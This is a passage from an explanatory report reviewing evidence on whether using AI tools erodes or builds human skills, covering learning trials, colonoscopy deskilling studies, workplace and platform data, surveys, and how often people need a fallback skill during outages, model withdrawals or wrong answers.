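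The gain after a week is less certain than the gain on the first test, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. But students who had used AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test, for example by looking things up. When Contractor and Reyes excluded those who admitted it, the gain on that test fell to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second test, so the later result may be more trustworthy.

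Different incentives and instructions may explain why these students gained when the programmers lost. Both groups had GPT-4o and up to 35 minutes, but the programmers received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could. The students knew the aim was to learn, and every correct answer earned them a ticket in a prize draw. Most students used the full 35 minutes, with or without AI, so those with AI put the time it saved into other parts of the work. They spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching.

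The tests also differed in how they related to the work the AI did. A student can leave some of the writing to a chatbot and still read about CRISPR, which was the subject of the test. The programmers, however, were supposed to learn Trio by writing the code. Contractor and Reyes might have found a different result if they had tested how well students could organise an essay after a year of leaving some of the writing to a chatbot. They don't claim that AI will improve learning in general, because many students outside the laboratory probably use it to finish sooner.

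Aysa Fan also describes a 2025 trial with 117 people, by a different Fan and colleagues. ChatGPT improved participants' essays but made no detectable difference to what they knew afterwards or whether they could apply it to something new. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect on either. Even if the participants were split evenly into two groups, the margin of error would be about 0.36 standard deviations either way, which is larger than most of the effects in this section.

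Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other trials in which students learned with or without AI and then took a test without it. On average, learning with AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29, though the results varied widely.

- In Sierra Leone, 48 maths classes took part in a trial of a tutoring feature in Google's Gemini. The classes that used it in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks gained 0.26 standard deviations.
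- Nigerian secondary pupils who practised English with a chatbot in sessions led by a teacher gained 0.24.
- University students in Nottingham who used ChatGPT without restrictions to study Esperanto did about as well as those without it.
- In Munich, neither ChatGPT nor a specially designed tutor made a difference to what students learned from a programming exercise, though both helped them do the exercise.

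This average is evidence against the view that AI generally harms learning. But it covers only students, which excludes the programmers and Liu and colleagues' online participants, and it also omits Barcaui's trial. It is probably also too high. Fan cites a review of AI in maths education that found signs of substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results are more likely to be published. In another review, only 21% of the 56 studies had enough participants to meet the minimum standard for detecting an effect.

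Coaching produced the largest gain in a large trial. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 people to comfort a chatbot that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost their job. Each participant had three conversations and wrote every message themselves. Between conversations, some received feedback from an AI coach, such as suggestions to ask more questions and give less unrequested advice. Their later conversations improved by 0.98 standard deviations relative to people who practised without feedback. Two short videos of a human coach produced a gain of 0.55, and the videos and AI coach together produced 1.26.

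A language model scored these conversations for the same habits the coach had taught, so the scores may partly reflect how well people followed instructions. But human judges who compared pairs of conversations mostly agreed with the model. Kumar and colleagues estimate that a judge would prefer a conversation from after the coaching about two times out of three. The coaching and conversations all took place in one session, with a chatbot as the person in distress, so it is unknown whether anyone became better at comforting a friend.

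People could also use AI instead of a human tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American entrance exam for postgraduate study. It found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, meaning within 0.25 standard deviations of each other. That margin is fairly loose, since it is larger than the average effect in the 14 trials.

### Hints, answers and who does the thinking

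The usual explanation for these mixed results is that people learn while using AI only if they still do the thinking themselves. Psychologists had evidence for something similar before chatbots. Practice that feels harder because people have to recall things and correct their own mistakes often produces longer-lasting learning than practice that goes smoothly. Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork call these obstacles "desirable difficulties".

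The best test of this explanation is to give everyone the same AI and randomly assign how they use it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did this. The table shows how much nudging people to do more of the thinking raised their later scores without AI, compared with people who used the same AI without the nudge.

| What the researchers added | Gain in unaided score, in standard deviations |
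|---|---|
| Hints in place of answers (Bastani and colleagues) | 0.18 |
| A structured sequence of prompts | 0.78 |
| Written advice on using AI to learn, first experiment | 0.22 |
| Written advice on using AI to learn, second experiment | None |
| A requirement to take notes | 0.13 to 0.14 |
| A tutor that guides students step by step | None |

Four of the six experiments support the explanation. The largest gain, 0.78, comes from a trial with only 95 students, so it is probably an overestimate. In the experiment with written advice, students pasted fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores were no higher. Another of the 14 trials is evidence against the explanation. Students in Berlin who could use an AI tutor throughout a study session gained 0.34 standard deviations, while those who first had to read alone for ten minutes gained only 0.13, which could have been chance. If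 more independent effort always led to more learning, the second group should have done better.

These gains are also measured against people who used AI without the nudge. Bastani and colleagues' hint-giving tutor was better than the ordinary chatbot but no better than having no AI. That trial suggests that hints avoided the chatbot's harm, but it doesn't show that pupils learned more with them than without AI.

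Teachers designed the hints for Bastani and colleagues' tutor, so some of its advantage over a tool that gives answers may have come from good teaching material. Assigning people a tool also doesn't determine how much they think, and none of the trials in Fan's review assigned people to do more or less thinking. Fan points out that a student can click through hints passively, while another who gets a full answer may check every line.

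Leaving more of the thinking to the learner can also go too far. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) that gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback. Students who were told what to fix had almost three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only questions to reflect on. A mixture of the two worked best. Students can revise an assignment without learning from it, but a beginner who doesn't know what to do with a question won't learn much from being asked it.

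### Comparing people by how they chose to use AI

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers in the AI group and sorted them into six patterns based on how they chose to use the same AI. The seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, about the same as people without AI. The four who had the AI write everything averaged 39%. Two others had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86%.

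These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. The two who asked follow-up questions may have been more curious or have known more about this kind of programming to begin with, and might have scored 86% however they used it. Contractor and Reyes's comparison has the same weakness. Students who had the AI write for them lost their advantage within a week, while those who used it to explain things kept most of theirs. But only 9% of the students who used AI, about six people, were in the first group.

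Liu and colleagues had larger groups, and their results show how much it can matter that people chose how to use the AI. In the second fractions trial, people who mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, and people who asked for hints solved 76%. The 37 people who had access to the chatbot but reported not using it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the people without AI, who had practised in much the same way. The most likely reason for that 12-point difference is that people who don't use a chatbot that would give them the answers tend to be better at fractions or more willing to work at them. Choosing hints over answers is probably a sign of ability or motivation too, so the hint group's higher score may not be due to the hints.

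These groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems at the start, which suggests to Liu and colleagues that they began with similar skill. But those problems were one-step fractions, so they are a poor test of differences in skill among people who can all solve them. Comparing people by random assignment gives a better estimate of the effect of using AI. The offer of AI lowered the average by six points, and 88% of those who received it used it. If the offer made no difference to the rest, using AI lowered users' average by about seven points, well below the 12-point gap between the answer-seekers and people without AI.

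Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to get around the problem by varying how many points people lost when they asked for help. Their 124 participants solved puzzles that required putting six objects in order from five clues. They first worked alone, then spent 20 minutes in which some could ask for help, and then worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct place of one object. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points for each request. The study assigned the size of the deduction at random, so any difference between the two deduction groups can't be due to who chose to ask.

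People asked for help an average of 6.7 times when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it was expensive. All three groups got faster at the puzzles. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order fits the idea that asking for help gets in the way of learning, but the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues count a result as significant if it would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, and they test only for differences in the direction they expected. Neither the difference in requests nor the difference in improvement would be significant by the usual standard. In the final round, the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group was clearly slower, at 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for people without AI.

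One reason for the weak result is that 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did. Another is that the help was closer to a hint than an answer, since someone who learned the place of one object still had to work out the other five.

Wu and colleagues also measured how long people worked on each puzzle before first asking for help. Those who worked alone for longer improved more, while the number of requests made no difference after accounting for initial ability. This fits the idea that thinking matters more than how often someone uses AI. But people chose how long to try before asking, so this again compares different kinds of people, as Wu and colleagues make clear.

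Together, the experiments that assigned how people used AI are reasonably good evidence that the way people use it affects what they learn. They are weaker evidence about the size of the effect, which comparisons between people who chose how to use AI probably exaggerate. The evidence from the Middlebury students suggests, more precisely, that whether people hand over some thinking matters less than whether they hand over the part that teaches what they will need later.

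### Short trials, mostly with beginners

Liu and colleagues' participants used AI for ten to fifteen minutes, and Shen and Tamkin's for at most 35. The Sierra Leone study lasted eight weeks, which is unusually long for this kind of research. A small loss in each session might add up over years of schooling. But students who do badly in an exam may also change how they use AI, which they can't do in a single session. Testing models in which skill declines at a steady rate requires evidence over months or years, which these trials can't supply.

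Shen and Tamkin's programmers had to ask a chat assistant questions and paste its code into their own. Newer AI agents write, run and correct code by themselves, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from using these. But the agents also make it less likely that a programmer will need to know how Trio works, so the loss of skill may be greater but matter less.

Most participants were learning something new, so the effect on experts is unclear. Contractor and Reyes mention one experiment that compared senior and junior patent lawyers. In it, Autor and colleagues (2026) found that using an AI drafting assistant improved the senior lawyers' later work without it, but not the junior lawyers'. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from what the AI wrote. Other evidence on experienced workers, such as the contested colonoscopy study and data on customer-service agents during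 AI outages, doesn't come from experiments of this kind.

The trials also rarely measure whether anyone needed the skill afterwards. They help to estimate how much skill is missing, but not $p$, the chance that someone will need it, or $C$, the loss if they need it and don't have it. For Trio, $C$ is usually small. The programmers without AI learned what they knew about Trio in less than 35 minutes, so one who had AI write the code could catch up in about that long when the need arose. $C$ is larger when someone has to fix a fault in a running system immediately.

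For the Turkish pupils, the larger loss may be $V$, the value of the skill for learning other skills. Liu and colleagues make this argument about fractions, which pupils need to understand before they can learn algebra, even though a calculator can do them. A pupil who is five marks behind after one topic might catch up within a week or fall further behind in the next. Bastani and colleagues gave their exam too early to show which happened.

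## Studies and surveys of people already using AI

Most experiments that take AI away last minutes or weeks, and most of the people in them are still learning. People who use AI in their jobs may rely on it for years, and their mistakes can hurt others. But researchers can seldom decide who uses AI at work, so they have to find a fair comparison in whatever records the workplace keeps.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

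The best-known attempt is the contested colonoscopy study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres introduced the marking software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the examination date. The doctors therefore still did some colonoscopies without it, and Budzyń and colleagues could compare these with colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived.

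When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before they started using AI and in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) afterwards. This is a fall of six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the doctors did get worse by six points, they missed adenomas in about 60 more patients in every 1,000.

The trial randomised which days used AI, but the fall in detection comes from a before-and-after comparison that was not randomised. Anything else that changed that winter could have caused it. The usual way to account for such changes is to compare similar clinics that had no AI in the same months, which the study did not do. If detection at those clinics had also dropped by four points, for example, AI could explain only two points of the six-point fall.

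The supply of patients did change. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three. The extra patients probably replaced people who would have come for screening, so the doctors may not have been much busier, but their patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything because the records gave no reason for the examination in 37% of cases.

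The results with the software switched on also make a change in patients seem likely. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before they had the software. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Either these doctors had become so much worse that they found fewer adenomas with AI than they once had without it, or there were fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, and suggest that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefits because the doctors in them had already become worse without it. The second explanation seems at least as likely. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% is also small enough to be chance.

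If the doctors did get worse, they may have lost attention rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who keeps this habit on days without AI will miss growths that they could still recognise if they searched for them. The speed of the decline also suggests a loss of attention. The detection rate fell by about a fifth in three months, from 28.4% to 22.4%, among doctors who still did almost half of their colonoscopies unaided. Greek teachers who weren't teaching at all lost between 4% and 17% of their skill in a year. A detection rate isn't the same as a skill, but it would be surprising if doctors with decades of practice forgot so much faster. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to settle this.

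It is also unclear how much harm the missed adenomas would do. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, at nearly the same rate in both periods, about 62 and 63 per 1,000 colonoscopies. But they found too few to rule out a fall of nearly half.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They called this "skill reallocation" and thought it would be dangerous only if hospitals failed to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is off or wrong. This is possible, but the study didn't measure those other tasks. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors said their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

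### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. Two other groups have looked for the same effect in colonoscopy and haven't found it.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

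| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well after they stopped using AI as before they started. The experienced doctors' performance barely changed at any stage, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a moderate loss is still possible.

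AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may have paid little attention to it, in which case it wouldn't have weakened their skills. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret. By the final stage, these doctors had been in the study for about two years on average, and they might have improved in that time if they hadn't had AI. If so, their flat results could mean that AI kept them from learning some of what they otherwise would have.

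Pedersen and colleagues explain the difference between the Norwegian and Polish results by timing. The Polish doctors' unaided work got worse while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish decline could therefore go away if those doctors stopped using AI too. This fits the idea that they lost attention rather than skill.

It fits less well with evidence from Japan. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), studied a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years of AI use in those rooms, detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the analysis covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. The study wasn't randomised,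 and over three years, ordinary experience could have hidden a modest loss of skill.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, notes that doctors working without AI found more of the larger adenomas than doctors working with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The two groups of patients may instead have differed, despite the researchers' efforts to match them. But if the letter is right, the adenoma detection rate is a poor measure of what patients need from a doctor, and all these studies could miss a harmful change in skill.

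Together, the Norwegian and Japanese results make it unlikely that using AI for a few months does serious, permanent damage to an experienced doctor's ability to find polyps. They don't rule out a small loss, or carelessness on days when the software is off.

### When the tool breaks down

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a more hopeful result among customer-support agents who had an AI assistant suggesting replies during chats. The assistant helped novices and less skilled agents most. Yao (2026) reports in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that during outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned something from it.

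An outage is a useful test because the agents don't choose when to work without AI. On an ordinary day, someone who works without it may do so because the task is easy or because they are unusually good at it. During an outage, everyone loses AI at once, and the same people keep doing the same job. They also can't prepare, unlike students who know an exam is coming.

But outages tend to be short, so this test can't show what an agent would remember after six months without the tool. Agents also get faster with experience, so the comparison has to allow for what they would have learned anyway. Handling chats quickly is also only part of the job, since a fast answer can be wrong.

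Customer support may be an unusually good job for learning from AI. Support agents read each suggestion before deciding whether to send it, and then see how the customer reacts. Many customers have the same problems, so a good reply is worth remembering. An agent who has read the right explanation of a billing error 50 times can probably type it without help. By contrast, polyp-marking software marks a spot on the screen, which teaches a doctor little about how to search the next bowel.

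Yao also cites a study of taxi drivers by Kanazawa and colleagues, in which AI route suggestions made less skilled drivers more productive without making them more skilled. A driver can follow a suggested turn without learning why it was a good one. So it matters whether the tool's output contains the knowledge the worker would otherwise need, in a form the worker learns while using it.

### A year with cancer specialists

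Planning radiation treatment involves more judgement than answering most support chats. Clinicians have to destroy a tumour while sparing the organs around it, and several plans may be acceptable. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study in a North American hospital system that had started using AI to draft these plans. The 42 participants included 15 radiation oncologists, as well as physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who design the plans in detail. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched people work in 52 sessions.

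According to the hospital's own figures, planning with the system was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. After some months, however, staff began to describe changes that these figures didn't measure. One senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." In difficult cases, he less often sensed immediately that something was off in a plan. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

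Most of this evidence is people's own account of their skill. Ehsan and colleagues also asked a couple of staff to make a plan without AI during a workshop. The staff took longer than they used to, but the researchers describe this as an informal exercise. The workshops may also have influenced what people reported. After one discussion of skill loss, participants recalled near-misses that they had never connected with it before. The connection may be real, or participants may have found a new explanation for ordinary slips.

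The observations of people at work are more convincing, though they show how much practice people get rather than how skilled they are. One dosimetrist normally made three or four candidate plans by hand. When she had the AI's plan, she often stopped at one or two, and told the researchers that the AI's plan looked good enough. The plans remained acceptable, so the hospital had no reason to notice, but she was getting perhaps half as much practice. Staff were more careful with rare or complicated cases, and one senior oncologist ignored the AI's plan for those. That probably keeps some of the most important skills in use, at least among people who learned them before the AI was introduced.

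Some staff arranged their own practice. One made at least one plan a week without AI. Another ran a weekly bet on what the AI would propose, and the colleague with the closest prediction won a coffee. When a physicist argued for regular manual practice, an administrator answered, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." But the hospital could have its staff make one plan a week by hand and still keep nearly all of that gain. Whether it should depends on what it would lose if the system failed or proposed a bad plan, and nobody in the exchange had an estimate of that.

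### Records of practice

Online platforms record how millions of people practise, and some also test what they have learned. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses data from ALEKS, a maths platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things on the screen. In its data, supervised and unsupervised test results moved in opposite directions after ChatGPT's release.

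In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school. It didn't detectably change among ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use chatbots. These figures come from 3.2 million interactions. A separate set of placement tests makes it unlikely that students became quicker at word problems for a reason other than chatbots, because the time spent on them fell by about 12% in unsupervised tests but didn't change in supervised ones.

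The evidence that students learned less comes from a much smaller set of 6,698 answers. Most placement questions depend on how the student has done so far, which makes it hard to compare one year with another. The researchers therefore used only the extra questions, about one in 30, that the software picks regardless of the student's earlier answers. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students used to get 70% of word problems right, they would now get about 64% right. Given the margin of error, the new figure could be as low as 57% or just under 70%.

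The platform doesn't record who used a chatbot, and the study times and test answers come from different sets of data, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed through their word problems were the ones who later got them wrong. Chatbots have also become better at reading graphs, which would make the comparison understate AI's effect. Most of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, but the result doesn't make the product look good. This is fairly good evidence that many students now skip part of the work, and weaker evidence about how much less they learn as a result. The harm is mostly that students fail to learn the material, rather than lose skills they already had, because they were meeting it for the first time or nearly so.

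Yao tries to distinguish people who let AI replace their practice from people who use it to practise better. The study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers solve puzzles and compete for a skill rating. They can use AI when they practise. Some also enter the International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils. Both contests hold supervised finals without AI.

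Codeforces doesn't record AI use, so Yao looks for signs of it in people's submissions. Someone who submits AI-written code should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall, and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao combines these three signs into a score for how closely a person's practice resembles working with AI.

Among users who hadn't reached either of the supervised contests, a score one standard deviation higher went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller. This is a small difference, since the average gain was 300 points and, by the usual rating formula, a player with an 18-point advantage wins about 53% of the time. Among users who had reached those contests, the relationship was weaker and could have been zero. Among university contestants who had started competing after AI coding tools arrived, those whose practice had shifted more towards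 the AI pattern did slightly better in the finals, solving about 0.16 more problems for each standard deviation of shift, when the average was 4.8.

Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, remove people who let it do their practice for them and leave those who use it in ways that help them learn. Gaessler and Piezunka had earlier found that training with computers raised chess players' ratings. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to think about every move.

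The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin:

- A person who has learned to test their code carefully before submitting it would also succeed more often at the first attempt.
- The change in how people practised didn't begin at the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and it wasn't largest on the easy problems where AI was most likely to get the answer right.
- Among ordinary users, those whose own practice shifted most towards the AI pattern didn't gain less than the others, which is odd if AI was holding them back.
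- The result from the finals rests on 67 contestants who started in the AI era, and each score belongs to a team of three.

Yao acknowledges that other trends could explain the change in practice, and describes the split between replacing and complementing practice as an inference. The split is consistent with the experiments that assigned people different ways of using AI, which are stronger evidence for it.

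### What people say in surveys

In 2025, Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. Trust in AI may make people careless, or people may sensibly check less when the AI does the task well. In either case, they were reporting how much effort they made, and people can make less effort without losing skill.

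In a 2026 survey, 70% of US nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills. A hospital that wants its staff to accept AI should take these fears seriously, but they don't show how many people have lost skill. A physician who has noticed a decline in their own work would give the same answer as one who has only read about the Polish study. Worry could also rise without any change in skill, or stay low while people lose skill without noticing.

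BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI, and General Assembly, which sells training courses, both surveyed executives in 2026. Executives' views of their employees' skills are second-hand reports. Both firms can also expect more business if executives come to believe that their staff lack skills. This may affect which questions the firms ask and which results they put in the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false.

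Surveys may understate how much students use AI to cheat. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites large surveys in which high-school students reported little or no more cheating after ChatGPT's release than before. Over a similar period, however, high-school students on ALEKS cut their time on word problems by almost a third. The surveyed students may have been embarrassed to admit cheating, or may not have considered using a chatbot cheating. When other researchers used methods that make cheating easier to admit, between 20% and 34% of college students said they had used AI to cheat.

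Surveys are a good way to learn where people are worried, which tasks they have handed over and whether their employer gives them time to practise, but someone has to test them to find out whether they can still do the work.

### What millions of conversations leave out

Anthropic's Economic Index, the largest public source of company data on how people use AI products, draws on more than four million conversations. These show which tasks people bring to the chatbot, and whether they hand over the whole task or work through it with the AI. By one count, people work through the task with the AI in about 57% of conversations.

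Fan explains why even this much data can't show whether users are gaining or losing ability, and distinguishes the skill people already have from the formation of new skill. Suppose two programmers have identical conversations with a chatbot and paste in the same function. One has written such functions a hundred times and loses a little practice at most. The other has never written one and has missed a chance to learn how.

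To tell them apart, someone would have to test both without AI. Fan writes $K_0$ for a person's unaided ability at the start and $K_1$ for their unaided ability after a period of using AI, so the change is

$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0.$$

Conversation records contain the finished work but neither number. The work can improve while the person's knowledge declines ($\Delta K$ is negative). But $\Delta K$ alone doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because people also learn without it. Measuring that effect would require giving the same tests to comparable people who don't use AI.

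Skilled workers, who have the most existing skill to draw on, probably make up much of the data in these records. Fan matched Anthropic's figures to 670 US occupations and found that people use AI far more for the tasks of occupations that usually require a degree than for those that require little preparation. A company that sees its expert users getting more done could easily miss what is happening to beginners. Yet the data also includes many beginners, since coursework accounts for roughly one conversation in eight. Students simply asked for an output and received it in nearly half of the roughly 575,000 conversations in another Anthropic dataset. Some of them may have then studied the answer closely, but the records can't show which ones.

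Records from ALEKS and Codeforces are more informative than those from general chatbots because both platforms have built-in tests or contests. Linking chatbot records to school grades afterwards is a poor substitute. Fan tried this with 181 university students whose conversations and grades were public. The students did much better on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams. But the exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

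Fan proposes asking students for permission to link their chatbot conversations to their results on supervised tests of the same topics, including a later test and one with unfamiliar problems. Some students would get a chatbot that gives answers, and others one that gives hints or comments on their own attempts. The study would have to be large, because Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and even a simple comparison of two groups needs about 3,100 students to detect an effect of 0.1 reliably. Companies already offer "learning modes" that hold back answers, and millions of students use their products, so finding enough participants shouldn't be the main obstacle. But as of mid-2026, Fan had found no public study of whether students learn more with any of these modes.

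## How often an automated skill is still needed

In the cost comparison, whether people will miss a skill they lose by using AI depends on $p$, the chance that they need it during the year anyway. Even a perfect measurement of how much skill they lose wouldn't show this. People need the skill when they can't get access to the AI, and they may also need it while the AI is working, because somebody has to judge whether its work is any good.

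### Outages

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected the services' own availability figures in early September 2026. Over the previous 90 days, ChatGPT was down for about 8 hours (99.64% availability) and Claude's website for about 13 (99.4%). If outages are equally likely at any time, someone with a 40-hour week lost about two working hours with ChatGPT or three with Claude. Uptime Institute (2026) estimates that businesses that connect their own software to Claude lost roughly 20 hours in the 90 days to late April, which it calls substandard for business use.

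Other counts look much worse. IsDown's *LLM Providers Status Report December 2025* lists more than 180 hours of incidents each at Anthropic and OpenAI, about a quarter of the month, but in many of these incidents some models only returned more errors than usual. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that days of high disruption, when users report more than ten times a service's median daily number of problems, rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, and had almost no reports in early 2025, so growth in the number of users could explain much of the rise.

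Most office work can wait two hours, so a two-hour outage is a poor reason to keep a skill. Outages are a better reason when the work can't wait. An emergency at a random moment has about a 1 in 170 chance of falling during an outage of Claude's website, which is too high for a hospital to ignore.

A second subscription helps less than the percentages suggest. If ChatGPT and Claude failed independently, both would be down at the same time for about three minutes in 90 days. But on 3 September 2026 alone, their officially logged incidents overlapped for 78 minutes, although not every user lost service for all of that time. Grok also had trouble that day. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) includes Gemini among the failures, but Notebookcheck found no official notice of a Gemini outage. Nobody has established a common cause, and customers usually can't tell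 which services depend on the same data centres.

### When a government withdraws a model

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control order that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Some "trusted" American organisations got Mythos 5 back in late June. The government then lifted the controls, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access on 1 July, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

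Nineteen days is about 5% of a year, nearly nine times the share of the summer that Claude's website was down. But Anthropic's customers didn't have to go back to working by hand, because the older Claude Opus 4.8 remained available, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so hardly anyone could have forgotten a skill by relying on it. Losing a model that people had used for years would be a harder test.

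One withdrawal is too few to estimate how often withdrawals will happen. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the controls. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* points out that the department gave no criteria for doing so, and that business customers received no notice the first time. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes the government's new arrangements for AI models as a de facto licensing system, whose framework was still unpublished in October.

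### Another AI as the fallback

Customers who lose one model will usually switch to another. Downloadable models are the safest substitute, because nobody can switch off a copy that runs on the customer's own computer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far they trail the best closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each one's score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a typical lag of about four months.

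If these lags apply to ordinary work, they greatly weaken the case for a human fallback. A model that is six months behind can do most of what people handed to AI more than six months ago. The tasks it can't do are mostly ones that people handed over recently and still remember how to do. At the rates Dinerstein and colleagues estimated for Greek teachers, a person loses between 2% and 9% of a skill after six months without practice.

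A substitute with a similar benchmark score may still be unable to do a particular firm's work, and somebody has to set it up and test it before the emergency. The strongest downloadable models also need expensive hardware. Smaller ones run offline on a good desktop computer or even a phone, but Notebookcheck warns that they don't match the large cloud models. Any of these models may fail during a long power cut.

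### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why people make a poor fallback for automated systems in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it can't handle a situation. These situations are unusual and take more skill than routine operation. But operators used to build that skill through the routine work that the machine now does.

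Watching the machine is also hard, because people can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens, and they may be unable to follow how a computer reached its decision. Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of automated plants had once run them by hand. Their successors would lack that experience, so a good early safety record could be misleading. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would have the least practice at stepping in.

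The argument is convincing when one operator runs one plant, and it fits the 747 pilots, who flew well by hand but navigated badly. It is weaker when many machines share a few experts. Singh and colleagues mention that Waymo's driverless cars call a remote specialist when the road is ambiguous. If each of 3,000 cars needed help only once a month, ten specialists would still take about ten calls a day each and stay in practice. But they would be overwhelmed if a storm made all 3,000 cars call at once.

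### Wrong answers

A wrong answer can be harder to notice than an outage because it can look just like a right one. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures a "hallucination rate", which is the share of factual questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer, out of all those it fails to answer correctly.

A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right. With a rate of 50%, it answers 20 of the other 40 wrongly and declines to answer 20. With a rate of 5%, it answers two wrongly and declines 38. A model with a higher rate can still make fewer mistakes if it gets more questions right. One that gets 90 right and has a rate of 50% makes five mistakes, while one that gets 40 right and has a rate of 10% makes six.

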